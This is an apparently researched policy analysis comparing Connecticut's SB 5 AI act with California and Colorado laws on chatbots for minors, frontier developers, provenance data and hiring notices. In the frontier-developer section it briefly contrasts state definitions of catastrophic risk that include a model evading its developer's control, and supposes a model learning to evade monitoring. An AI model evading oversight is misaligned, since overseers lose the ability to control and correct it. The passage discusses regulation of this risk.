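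SB 5 doesn't require chatbot operators to check users' ages, and it exempts an operator from the bans if, before providing the chatbot, it had reason to believe the user was an adult. A 15-year-old who enters a false birth date when she signs up gives the operator such a reason. If she later mentions her ninth-grade homework, the operator also has reason to believe she is a child, but the exemption still seems to apply. That would be a large loophole, because it is easy to lie about one's age on a sign-up form. The Attorney General could argue that the operator provides the chatbot anew in each conversation, so what it learned in earlier conversations counts. The wording allows this reading but doesn't require it.

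### California's second chatbot law

California went further in 2026. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* recounts that in 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed AB 1064, a bill with more substantial limits on chatbots. On September 10, 2026, he signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. The legislature had passed it by votes of 39 to 0 and 64 to 4, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law.

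The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), covers much of the same conduct as SB 5 but adds a good deal:

| For users under 18 | Connecticut, SB 5 | California, Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2027 | Main duties July 1, 2027 |
| When the rules apply | The operator knows or has reason to believe that the user is a minor | The operator determines every user's age or protects everyone as a child |
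| Time limits | Tools for minors and parents to manage screen time | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes this |
| Memory of past chats | No rule | Off by default, with exceptions from age 16 |
| Romance | Banned | Banned |
| Claims to have feelings | Banned as a way to stop the child leaving | Banned |
| Therapy | Allowed on conditions | Allowed only for a regulated medical device designed for it |
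| Required safeguards | Measures that meet or exceed industry standards | Reasonable measures |
| Risk assessment | None | Before each new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Independent audit | None | Required |
| Who can sue | The Attorney General | Public prosecutors, and a child who suffers actual harm or a parent on the child's behalf |

The age rule probably makes the biggest difference in practice. In California, an operator that doesn't know a user's age has to find out or treat the user as a child. Eichen and Leong explain that an app's operator can mostly rely on an age bracket that the phone's operating system collects at account set-up and passes on. On the web, where that signal may be missing, operators will have to meet a standard that the state's Attorney General is still writing. The draft rules would accept facial age estimation or an identity document, but not a user's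 own statement of their age. The 15-year-old with the false birth date would therefore be more likely to get the protections in California than in Connecticut, but adults would have to go through age checks too.

The risk assessment is the kind of risk mandate that SB 5 leaves out. Before releasing a chatbot, an operator that admits children must evaluate it for harms such as severe psychological harm and unlawful discrimination. The operator must document its testing, including which public benchmarks it consulted, and take measures that reasonably mitigate the risks it finds. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, describe Adam's Law as the only US law that requires both a comprehensive risk assessment for child users and independent child safety audits from operators of companion chatbots.

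The public won't see much of those audits. According to the California Senate's press release, the findings go to the Attorney General. But CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) reports that under the law as enacted, the Attorney General can obtain an audit report only for cause and must keep it confidential.

Under California's statute, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. The operator must notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. SB 5 has no rule on notifying parents in either situation. News coverage has also overstated California's rule, with Lecher reporting that operators will have to alert parents whenever a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

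In California, Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors. The deletion has no delayed start, so it should take effect with the rest of the law on January 1, 2027, but most of the replacement duties don't begin until July 1. For those six months, Connecticut law would give a 13-year-old more specific protection from a romantic chatbot than California law would, though SB 243's general crisis protocol would still apply in California.

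Families have more legal recourse in California in both periods. SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for the greater of $1,000 per violation or actual damages, plus legal fees. According to the California Senate, Adam's Law separately lets children and parents sue over actual harm from breaches of the rules on crisis referrals, parental notice, default settings and harmful outputs. A parent apparently couldn't sue just because an operator skipped its risk assessment. In Connecticut, any penalty under SB 5 goes to the state, although a family could still try an ordinary product liability or negligence claim.

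Both states' rules on therapy may change again. California's legislature also passed SB 903, which would forbid anyone from offering psychotherapy through companion chatbots. In mid-September, Tobey and colleagues listed it among the bills awaiting Newsom's decision.

### Developers of the largest models

Section 2 of SB 5 deals with much larger dangers. It defines a "frontier developer" as a company doing business in Connecticut that trains, or intends to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

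The section protects employees who report a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must do so either by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form doesn't count.

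The single-incident requirement excludes some serious harms. If a model took $2 billion through thousands of small frauds over two years, the developer could argue that no single incident had crossed the threshold.

Much of this comes from California's SB 53, which the Governor of California (2025) listed in October 2025 as already signed. SB 53 uses the same thresholds for computing power, revenue, deaths and damage. But its definition of catastrophic risk also includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user, and SB 5's definition leaves this out. So an employee in Connecticut who reports that a model has learned to evade monitoring would need reason to think this could lead to a weapon, a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes on a catastrophic scale.

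SB 5 gives whistleblowers three kinds of help:

1. No frontier developer may have a rule, policy or contract that allows retaliation against staff who use the state's existing whistleblower law, or against safety staff who reasonably believe that an issue they reported shows a catastrophic danger.
2. By January 1, 2027, large frontier developers need an anonymous reporting channel for safety staff, and have to keep each report away from any officer or director it accuses.
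3. Developers have to tell safety staff about these rights, for instance by a notice in the workplace.

"Safety staff" here means employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing certain serious risks. An engineer who happens to discover a danger while training the model may not qualify, though the existing whistleblower law would still protect an engineer who reported illegal conduct to a public body.

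The first protection is also oddly indirect, because it prohibits rules, policies and contracts that permit retaliation, but not retaliation itself. Suppose a researcher warns her manager that a new model gives expert help with chemical weapons, and the manager moves her to a pointless job. If the company has no written policy allowing this, the Attorney General would have to argue that the manager was enforcing an unwritten one.

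California's SB 53 has a similar whistleblower section, but it also lets the employee sue and recover legal fees. The larger difference is that SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They also have to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Connecticut's section includes a version of California's list of critical incidents, but uses it only to define which employees count as safety staff.

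On frontier AI, Connecticut adopted whistleblower protections like those in California's SB 53 but left out the public disclosure requirements. The omission may make little difference to Connecticut residents for now, since the same few companies fall under both laws and anyone can read what they publish for California. It would matter more if California repealed or weakened SB 53.

SB 5's penalties are also much lower. A large developer that breaks SB 53's publication and reporting duties can owe up to $1 million per violation. The maximum under SB 5 is $1,000 per violation, about what a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every minute. Connecticut's Attorney General can also seek an injunction, which would stay in force during an appeal, and recover the cost of the case if the state wins. Those powers are likely to deter a developer more than the fine.

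### Marking AI-generated media

Section 15 contains the rule on metadata, which the act calls provenance data, for popular image, audio and video generators. The rule has been in force since October 1, 2026.

The company has to include the data when its system creates a file or materially alters one. For example, an AI tool has to record that it removed a person from a wedding photo, but not that it cropped or brightened the photo. The company also has to make the data hard to remove, and the act refers to the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body, for this. Both duties apply only as far as is reasonable, and business-to-business uses and video games are exempt.

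Viewers have to look for such data, and it is often lost before the content reaches them. A screenshot of the wedding photo won't contain it, and platforms may strip metadata from uploaded files. Section 15 places no requirements on platforms, but the legislature directed the act's working group to propose a law requiring social media platforms to signal when they display synthetic content.

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, passed in 2024 and also applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. Like Connecticut's SB 5, it requires hidden data, but the company must also offer a free tool for detecting its own output and give users the option of a visible label. Amendments signed in October 2025, listed in O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025), moved the start to August 2026 and added duties for large platforms from January 2027 and for makers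 of cameras and other recording devices from January 2028. The platforms will have to show users when a file contains provenance data, and may not knowingly remove it.

A violation of SB 942 costs $5,000, and each day counts separately. Connecticut's maximum is also $5,000, but it applies only to wilful violations, and the text has no daily count. Only the Attorney General can enforce Connecticut's law, while in California only the Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can. A company that complies with California's rules will probably comply with Connecticut's, which makes section 15 easy to follow but also limits what it adds.

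### Paid AI subscriptions

Section 1 only requires disclosure, but it may cover more than its title suggests. Since October 1, 2026, a company selling an AI subscription to a Connecticut resident has had to disclose the key terms in writing and get the customer's written acceptance. The notice must cover any limits on use and whether the company can reduce what the customer gets. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot should learn before paying that the company can cap her messages at busy times or move her to a weaker model.

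The act defines AI technology as any product that uses or incorporates any form of AI. This definition covers a music service that recommends songs and a paid email service with an AI spam filter, though their providers may not think of themselves as selling AI.

It is also unclear whether customers must accept the key terms again at each renewal. The renewal notice only has to describe limits or powers that are new or different, but the company may not renew a subscription or collect the fee unless the customer has accepted the key terms in writing. Read strictly, this could require a click every month for a monthly plan. The more natural reading is that the first acceptance is enough until something changes. A company that wants to be safe can ask again whenever it changes a limit.

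### Feeds and warnings for minors

From January 1, 2028, section 39 will restrict how social media platforms choose what minors see. A platform may not use information about a user or the user's device to recommend or rank other people's posts unless it has determined that the user is an adult or has a parent's consent. Search results, private messages, and accounts the user has chosen to follow are exempt. Without a parent's consent, for example, a platform can't use a 15-year-old's viewing history to pick videos for her, but it can still show her posts from friends she follows.

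If her parent consents, other defaults still apply. She gets at most an hour a day of the personalised feed, and strangers can't message her. The platform can't notify her about recommended posts between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m. unless a parent separately agrees. It must also block "sensitive content", which means content that breaks the platform's own rules, so a platform with lax rules has little to block.

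SB 5 therefore gives minors a default time limit for personalised feeds but none for chatbots, where California has one.

Platforms must use commercially reasonable and technically feasible methods to determine users' ages. If they still can't tell, they may presume that the user is an adult, the reverse of California's approach to chatbots. This presumption covers only the feed. The same section requires a mental health warning, which a platform may omit only for users it has reasonably determined are not minors. The warning fills at least 75% of the screen for 30 seconds on the first visit of each day, and the user can't dismiss it. A smaller one appears after three hours and every hour after that. If the rule survives the free-speech challenges that such warnings attract, a 40-year-old whose age the platform can't determine would get a personalised feed but also a daily warning meant for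 children.

Platforms must also publish yearly figures on parental consent, default settings and time spent, by age and hour of day. The first set is due by March 1, 2028 and covers 2027, before any of the restrictions take effect. It could be a useful baseline if platforms have the data.

California had already restricted personalised feeds for minors in 2024. Its 2026 law, AB 1709, requires platforms either to stop offering "addictive" features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to users under 16 or to keep those users off entirely, according to Lecher. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged Newsom to veto it, arguing that it defined such features so broadly that it would amount to a ban on social media for under-16s. Connecticut's law also covers 16- and 17-year-olds, but it does not restrict infinite scroll and lets parents consent to the personalised feed.

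Section 39 is the only consumer rule in SB 5 that may allow private lawsuits. The sections on subscriptions, crisis protocols and generated media each give enforcement solely to the Attorney General, exclude the provision of the trade practices statute that lets private people sue, and state that they create no private right of action. Section 6, on chatbots and minors, contains only the grant of sole enforcement to the Attorney General, but that is probably enough to bar private suits, particularly as the Senate had removed an express right for parents to sue. Section 39 contains none of these limits and makes a violation an unfair trade practice.

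Courts usually assume that a legislature had a reason for leaving out words it used elsewhere in the same act. On that basis, a family could sue a platform that personalised a child's feed without consent. But the omission might be an oversight, since the Senate added the section in a late amendment. Either way, the trade practices statute requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, which is difficult to show when the app was free. A parent who made purchases that the feed promoted would have a better case than one whose child lost sleep.

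### AI in state agencies

Sections 37 and 38 have applied to the state government since October 1, 2026. An agency may not use AI in delivering public assistance, or in any function that materially affects people's rights, liberties, safety or welfare, unless it follows standards set by the Office of Policy and Management and the Department of Administrative Services. It must also post online the impact assessment it completes when acquiring an AI system, at least 60 days before deployment. If the social services department bought software to flag suspicious benefit claims and wanted to start using it on March 1, it would have to publish the assessment by the end of December.

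Sixty days gives lawyers and journalists a chance to object before anyone loses a benefit, which is more than a job applicant gets from the hiring notice. But the act lets the two departments decide what the assessment must contain, and it sets no penalty for an agency that skips it. It also requires the assessment when an agency buys or acquires a system, so an agency might argue that software its own staff wrote doesn't need one.

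The public inventory of state AI systems, due each year by December 31, must list each system's known risks to people and the date of its last impact assessment, which will make missing assessments easy to spot. SB 5 keeps an older provision requiring the Department of Administrative Services to check continually that no agency's AI results in unlawful discrimination or disparate impact.

### A trial of independent verification

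Under section 33, the Department of Consumer Protection will run the pilot of outside verification from July 2027 until June 2030, and developers don't have to take part. Verifiers may check for harms including injury, property damage and loss of privacy.

An applicant organisation must name the risks it will cover and propose an acceptable level for each, with measurable targets. For a chatbot, the risk might be self-harm and the target might be a maximum rate of harmful replies in a standard set of test conversations. The department then signs an agreement with each organisation, setting minimum standards and requiring it to reassess any model that changes materially.

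Developers would join mainly to be able to use the verification as evidence in private lawsuits. They could use it only for the specific risks it covered, and would lose that right if they acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required.

Verifiers might compete for customers by being lenient, especially if developers pay them, which the act neither requires nor rules out. Each verifier needs a policy on conflicts of interest. The department can also remove a verifier if a model it verified causes the harm the verifier was supposed to check for and a serious flaw in its methods was the cause, but this safeguard applies only after the harm has occurred.

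The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 18 months after it begins. Choosing the verifiers and agreeing on terms will take some of that time, so the first evaluation may cover very few verified models, and perhaps no lawsuits in which a developer has relied on verification.

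## Three views of SB 5

Almost nobody rejected all of SB 5. Even the groups that opposed it tended to like its AI academy and training programmes. The disagreement was about its rules for private companies. Labour and civil-rights groups wanted stricter rules. The legislators who wrote the act argue that narrow rules are better. Technology trade groups, some Republican legislators and the White House would rather states left the subject to Congress.

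Much of the public argument comes from a hearing on March 4, 2026, seven weeks before the Senate rewrote the bill. Some objections are therefore to wording no longer in the bill, and some praise is for rights that the Senate later removed.

### The case that SB 5 gives up too much

The unions that testified on SB 5 mostly liked it but wanted it to go further. Rochelle Palache, state director of the service workers' union SEIU 32BJ, called it a "promising start", according to the summary of testimony in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026). AFT Connecticut and the community college union 4Cs described it similarly. All three asked for a private right of action, so that workers could sue employers themselves. The Connecticut AFL-CIO, the state's union federation, also asked for one, as did Connecticut Voices for Children, an advocacy group that warned violations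 would otherwise be hard to correct.

Ed Hawthorne, the AFL-CIO's president, proposed one of the longest lists of changes. He wanted an impact assessment before any employer used an automated tool, and meaningful human review of every AI decision. He also wanted to delete two exceptions that are still in the act, one for trade secrets and one for cases where it is obvious that people are dealing with software.

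The case for these duties is that employers are better placed than applicants to find bias in a hiring tool. A rejected applicant who received a notice knows that a tool exists, but she can't tell from her own rejection whether it marks down women or older people. Finding out requires the results of hundreds of applicants, which the employer has but she doesn't. Without a duty to test, nobody may ever examine those results.

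People who already have jobs face the same difficulty. Arthur Bell of Teamsters Local 671 described an equipment operator with 30 years' experience and a perfect safety record who misses out on a job because an algorithm scored the last three GPS readings poorly. The operator wouldn't know why, or how to challenge it. Bell was testifying for SB 435, the stricter labour bill, at a hearing summarised in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) on that bill. SB 5 might not even entitle this operator to a notice, because it excludes scheduling decisions and perhaps also decisions based on productivity monitoring.

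The Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, the state agency that hears complaints of job discrimination, also supported SB 435. Its director, Tanya Hughes, testified that courts often focus on whether a decision maker intended to discriminate. Software has no intent in the usual sense, so she thinks existing law makes it hard to hold employers accountable. She described a system that identified the top performers in science and engineering as men and then rejected women.

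Her testimony matters because SB 5's defenders and its industry critics both rely on existing discrimination law to deal with biased tools. One answer to her is that a disparate impact claim doesn't require proof of intent. But such a claim usually needs statistics on how the tool treats different groups, which an audit would produce but SB 5's notice doesn't.

Some of the best-known advocacy groups made similar arguments about other bills:

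- The ACLU of Connecticut supported SB 435 for its bias audits, human oversight and transparency.
- Consumer Reports wanted SB 2, the earlier Connecticut bill, to guarantee explanations that consumers could act on, and a definition of automated tools that businesses couldn't sidestep.
- EPIC supported SB 2 as well, in EPIC's *Testimony in Support of Connecticut S.B. 2* (2025). In May 2026 it wrote that Colorado's legislature had removed "important safety and testing requirements" from that state's law, in EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

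None of these statements is about SB 5, so it is only a reasonable guess that all three find its hiring rules too weak.

The unions probably disagree with the final act more than their March testimony suggests. The bill they called a start still had an opt-out, a notice after an adverse decision and an appeal, none of which are in the act. A year earlier, the General Law Committee had argued for some of these provisions. Among its reasons for supporting SB 2, it said that consumers who received an adverse decision would learn how the company had made it and from what data, and could get mistakes fixed (Connecticut General Assembly, 2025).

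Employers replied mainly that testing is expensive and impractical. The CT River Valley Chamber of Commerce estimated that SB 435's audits would cost tens of thousands of dollars per system. The Connecticut Hospital Association said that hospitals often buy several systems from vendors and can't access the underlying data an auditor would need. Labor Commissioner Dante Bartolomeo noted that the state Labor Department, which would have approved the auditors, employs no AI specialists.

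The cost would be a serious problem for a small employer. The hospitals' objection is a weaker reason to have no testing, because if the hospital can't examine the tool and the vendor doesn't have to, nobody will. The objection better supports making the vendor test the tool once for all its customers, although a tool that is fair for hiring nurses in one city may not be fair for hiring porters in another.

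### The case that SB 5 is the better design

Supporters of SB 5 argue from the failure of SB 2, which tried to cover every kind of high-risk decision. CT Mirror (2026) reported from the Senate debate that the legislature instead targeted particular uses of AI and mostly avoided new requirements for the state's businesses. In Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Honig Votes to Protect Workers and Families* (2026), Senator Paul Honig said the bill dealt with "two concrete problems", namely chatbots and employers' lack of openness about AI in hiring. Rock Vitale, whose company Easie helps businesses adopt AI, told the committee that limiting the rules on automated decisions to employment was a "smart, focused approach".

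Business lawyers describe the act in much the same way. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) calls it "a set of separate AI bills linked together". Marmor and colleagues point out that it requires no risk assessments or internal governance from employers and avoids "algorithmic discrimination", a term that has drawn scrutiny in other states. These lawyers are telling clients what to expect, not endorsing the act, but their alerts help explain why business opposition was milder than it had been to SB 2.

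The votes support the claim that narrow rules can pass. Several House Republicans said the changes had addressed their concerns about small businesses, CT Mirror (2026) reported. David Rutigliano, the senior Republican on the General Law Committee, told the House, "This isn't overbearing, we're not stifling innovation." He later attended the signing.

However, the design may not be the only reason SB 5 passed. Governor Lamont had his own bills that year, on children's use of social media and chatbots and on a regulatory sandbox. The Senate folded parts of them into SB 5, so he couldn't veto Senator Maroney's AI rules without losing his own proposals. According to CT Mirror, this deal finally persuaded the House to hold a vote. The deal might have been enough to pass a somewhat stronger bill, and a narrow bill might have failed without it.

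Some reassurances given to House members were also too strong. Lawmakers said small businesses wouldn't be liable if an outside vendor used AI in their hiring, according to a story in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). The enacted text doesn't exempt small businesses. A café that hires through an agency may well be safe if only the agency runs the software, but a café that licenses screening software itself generally owes applicants the notice.

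Disclosure rules are arguably easier to enforce than a duty of reasonable care. To show that an employer had failed to take reasonable care, the Attorney General would have to establish which risks it should have foreseen and what a sensible company would have done about them, probably with expert witnesses on both sides. Under SB 5, he can ask to see the notice. This advantage shrinks if the employer argues that its software never meaningfully altered an outcome, because he then needs evidence about how the employer made its decisions.

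Finally, defenders argue that discrimination is already illegal, whatever technology an employer uses, but that applicants lack information. Attorney General William Tong had issued a memorandum in February explaining that Connecticut's existing discrimination laws apply to AI. Senate Majority Leader Bob Duff said at the signing that SB 5 "ensures workers know when AI is making decisions about their careers", according to the statement from Governor Lamont's office. John Murphy, who teaches digital media at the University of Connecticut, called the employment disclosures "reasonable and overdue".

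Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes the hiring rules as "a heads-up, not an audit or assessment", but adds that they go beyond notice because the provision on anti-bias testing strongly encourages employers to test. This is more careful than Maroney's claim in the governor's press release that the bill "shields residents from potential bias in the hiring process". A notice can shield applicants only indirectly, by leading someone to complain, and there is no evidence yet of how many will.

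The claim that disclosure works better than a duty to assess and reduce risk is easily confused with the claim that disclosure was the most Connecticut could pass. Some of SB 5's supporters may believe only the second, since Maroney spent two years on the broader bill and Tong called SB 5 "an important first step". A union official could accept the second claim and still think the act too weak.

### Who got what they asked for

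The table compares some of the requests at the March hearing on SB 5 with the enacted text.

| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Let workers sue | AFL-CIO, SEIU 32BJ, AFT Connecticut and others | Not under the hiring notice rules |
| Impact assessments before use | AFL-CIO | Only for state agencies |
| Human review of AI decisions | AFL-CIO | No |
| Close the safe harbour "loopholes" | SEIU 32BJ | The Senate removed the safe harbour programme |
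| Drop the opt-out and the notice after a decision | American Staffing Association | Yes |
| Give companies time to cure violations | NECTA, for cable and telecoms companies | Until the end of 2027, if the Attorney General offers it |
| Cover only decisions that no person oversees | NECTA | No, but the Senate narrowed the definition |
| Exempt small businesses | CBIA | No |
| Use independent organisations to verify AI systems | Fathom, which promotes the idea | A voluntary pilot |

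Employers did better than unions on hiring. CBIA takes some credit, saying it helped secure limits that include trade secret protection and enforcement by the Attorney General "rather than private lawsuits". It still opposed the hiring sections, and it was unhappy with the verification pilot because companies can't use their verification as a defense against the Attorney General. Its vice president, Chris Davis, said, "If verification is meant to encourage best practices, it needs to offer real value".

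### The case against state AI laws

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, asked the committee in March to pause the bill. In May, NetChoice, which represents online businesses, asked Lamont to veto it. Both argue that companies build and sell AI nationally, so each state that sets its own definitions and duties raises the cost of selling anywhere. CCIA (2026) warned of "inconsistent and potentially conflicting obligations" and said companies might limit features or withdraw services because they couldn't tell which rules applied.

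NetChoice (2026) argues that a patchwork of state laws hurts small companies most, because start-ups, unlike large companies, can't afford the lawyers needed to follow fifty sets of rules. NetChoice found it ironic that SB 5 would train people for an AI economy while making it too expensive for small companies to take part. Senate Minority Leader Stephen Harding worried about a state of 4 million people writing rules for a technology that was changing "by literally the second", and said, "This should be done at the federal level." The Trump administration also wants a single national standard. The AI company xAI has gone further and sued Colorado over its 2024 act.

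This complaint is stronger against some sections of SB 5 than others. The duties for frontier developers and for AI-generated media apply only to companies above high thresholds, so a start-up in Stamford can usually ignore them. The complaint is justified for the hiring rules, which have no such threshold. A company with ten staff that sells screening software in twenty states would have to check what each state required it to tell its customers.

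Apart from cost, NetChoice objects that many state duties "directly conflict with one another", but its letter gives no example of two duties that a company couldn't meet at the same time. The letter lists Colorado's act on high-risk systems, which the state's legislature voted to replace about a week later. That took one law off the list but gave companies a new one to learn.

CCIA also worries that legislation goes out of date. It argues that if legislators had written detailed rules for two-factor authentication, they might have blocked passkeys, a newer way of logging in without a password. This is a fair warning about laws that specify a technique, and it might apply to SB 5's section on AI-generated media, which refers to a particular industry standard. It has little bearing on a duty to tell applicants that software will rank them, which would make just as much sense for newer software.

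NetChoice also cites Tong's February memorandum in asking why Connecticut needs another law if consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws already apply to AI. The Connecticut Bankers Association raised the same doubt about the hiring rules. One answer is that the discrimination laws prohibit a result, while SB 5 requires the employer to tell each applicant about the tool beforehand. NetChoice replies that duties that nearly match existing ones are confusing, and it is right that companies will have to compare them. But its letter lists data correction and opt-out rights among the duplicated duties, although the Senate had already removed both from the hiring rules.

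The letter also predicts that employers will abandon anti-bias software, because under SB 5 using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim. That seems unlikely, since an employer with good test results can still present them as evidence.

NetChoice's First Amendment argument is stronger, at least on social media. It mainly objects to the mental health warning in section 39. Courts are fairly lenient when a law makes a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its product, but NetChoice argues that a warning about social media and young people's mental health is neither. It also cites a 2019 decision in which a federal appeals court rejected San Francisco's health warning for sugary drinks. The court found no good reason for that warning to cover 20% of an advertisement, and Connecticut's will fill at least 75% of the screen.

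Recent rulings in other states support NetChoice on this point. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts have blocked Colorado's social media warnings and a one-hour limit in Virginia comparable to Connecticut's. There is therefore a real risk that a court will block SB 5's warning before it takes effect in 2028. The hiring notices look much safer, because an employer that names its software and lists its data sources is stating plain facts about its own conduct.

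Age checks also worry people outside the industry. CT Mirror reports that parents and digital rights groups opposed the governor's social media bill, parts of which are now in SB 5, because platforms would have to collect more data about everyone to identify children. CCIA cites a 2022 review by France's data protection authority, which found no method of online age verification that was reliable, worked for the whole population and respected privacy. But NetChoice leaves out the presumption that users of unknown age are adults when it writes that platforms effectively can't personalise the feed of anyone they can't verify as an adult, so it overstates what section 39 requires.

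Some legislators objected to the process. Senator Rob Sampson complained that he had only just received the bill, and counted three or four complete rewrites in about 24 hours. His complaint was fair. Even CBIA, which had lobbied on the bill throughout, was still telling its members a week after the final vote that minors could sue over the chatbot rules, although the enacted text appears to rule that out.

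In the House, Representative Bill Buckbee said the rules for children felt "more like theater" because a state can do little to regulate the internet. He added that AI had written the questions he asked during the debate.

CCIA and the unions both doubt that notices achieve much, though they agree on little else. CCIA predicted that chatbot users would ignore repeated reminders that they were talking to AI, as they ignore cookie notices on websites. The same could happen in hiring. If most large employers use screening software by 2028, an applicant who sends out 60 applications may receive dozens of nearly identical notices and read none of them. That would weaken the argument of SB 5's defenders, which depends on people using the information.

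### The states' reply

State officials answer that nobody is offering the single national standard the industry wants. "We can no longer wait for Washington, D.C. to do the right thing", Lamont said at the signing. When the House passed SB 5, Tong said that "neither state nor federal law has kept pace" with AI. In March, Maroney said in Connecticut Senate Democrats' *General Law Committee Advances Bills to Strengthen Consumer Privacy* (2026) that "if Washington won't protect us, we will protect ourselves."

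Tong's statement is compatible with his February memorandum, though the two seem to conflict. Existing law can prohibit an employer from discriminating with AI without specifically addressing companion chatbots or whether employers must tell applicants that software will assess them.

Officials in other states have taken a similar position. EPIC reports that 40 attorneys general from both parties and hundreds of legislators opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. In March 2026, Duff, writing for the National Conference of State Legislatures, warned Congress against overriding state law in a package of children's online safety bills, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Duff Sends Letter Warning Congress* (2026). By June, states were increasingly regulating AI despite President Trump's warning not to, according to the Associated Press story *Trump tried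 to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026), published in CT Mirror.

Governors are less united. Jared Polis of Colorado publicly supported the moratorium, though his attorney general opposed it. NetChoice reminded Lamont that in 2025 his administration had worried about a state-by-state patchwork. Lamont changed his mind, possibly because Congress still hadn't passed a general AI law a year later, or because the bill by then included proposals of his own.

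The states' reply is a good answer to Harding as long as Congress does nothing. A legislator who leaves chatbots to the federal government, which has no law on them, is in practice choosing to have no specific rules. But the reply doesn't show that fifty state laws would be better than one national law of the same strength, and most of these officials don't claim that. Many of them object instead to Congress removing state rules without putting anything comparable in their place, as a moratorium would.

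Hawthorne cited a Gallup survey in which 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans favoured safeguards for AI. But people who want safeguards may not mind much which government writes them, and the figures don't show whether they would prefer a notice or an audit.

### Four questions behind the disagreement

The three sides have different priorities, but they also disagree about several things that evidence or a court could help to settle.

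1. **What did Connecticut give up relative to Colorado?** The complaint that SB 5 is a retreat is strongest against the risk mandates in Colorado's 2024 act. The loss looks smaller beside the 2026 act, which relies much more on disclosure, although Colorado will still let people correct wrong data and, in some cases, ask for a human to reconsider.

2. **Do disclosure and audits change what employers do?** The unions need audits to find bias that employers then fix. SB 5's defenders need applicants to act on notices, or employers to test their tools for fear that applicants will. If audits turn out to be a formality, SB 5 gave up less than the unions think. If applicants ignore notices, it achieved less than Maroney hopes.

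3. **Do the state laws conflict in practice?** An employer that can satisfy every state with one long notice has a paperwork problem. If one state requires what another forbids, no amount of paperwork will help, and the case for a national rule becomes much stronger.

4. **Can federal action displace them?** NetChoice advised Lamont to wait because a federal framework might supersede SB 5 and waste the money that companies had spent on complying. That was sensible advice only if federal action was likely to succeed fairly soon. An executive order and an act of Congress have very different powers over state law, so the answer may depend on which of them the federal government uses.

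## What Colorado required in 2024 and what replaced it

SB 5 gives job applicants far less than Colorado's 2024 act would have, and is closer to Colorado's 2026 act. Connecticut employers will have to tell applicants more before a decision than Colorado employers do, but SB 5, unlike Colorado's 2026 act, gives rejected applicants no rights after the decision.

### The 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered high-risk AI systems, meaning, as in SB 2, those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one. A decision was consequential if it had a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, at what cost or on what terms a Colorado resident got education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

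The committee version of SB 5 had an easily met test for a substantial factor. An output qualified if it helped in the decision and could alter the outcome. The act would have covered an employer even if its recruiter only glanced at a score and then made up her own mind.

Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Take a clothing retailer in Denver with 300 staff that screens applicants with ShelfRank, the imaginary product from the New Haven example. It would have had to:

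1. run a risk-management programme that set out who would look for discrimination and how they would reduce it
2. write an impact assessment of ShelfRank, and repeat it every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification
3. check every year that ShelfRank wasn't causing discrimination
4. publish a summary on its website of the high-risk tools it used and how it managed their risks
5. tell the Attorney General within 90 days if it discovered that ShelfRank had discriminated

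If the retailer did all this and met its duties to applicants, a court would presume it had used reasonable care. The programme only had to be reasonable given the retailer's size, the tools and data it used, and published standards such as the federal government's AI risk management framework.

The impact assessment had to cover the tool's purpose, its inputs and outputs, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it, and how the retailer would monitor the tool. But the act required only information that was reasonably known or available to the retailer, and it prescribed no statistical test. The retailer could apparently have written an acceptable assessment without counting how many women ShelfRank put near the bottom. The yearly check would have been harder to fake, since it is difficult to confirm that a tool isn't discriminating without looking at its results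 by group.

The public wouldn't have seen the assessments either. The Attorney General could demand them, but the act exempted them from Colorado's open records law.

A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time staff could skip the first four items if it did not train the tool on its own data, used it as the developer intended, and gave consumers any suitable impact assessment the developer had supplied. It still had to use reasonable care and provide the notices.

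ShelfRank's developer would have had to tell the retailer how it tested the tool for discrimination, what kinds of data it trained the tool on and what the tool's known limitations were. This partly answers the objection Connecticut's hospitals raised against SB 435, that a buyer can't assess software it can't see into, though the developer could still have withheld trade secrets.

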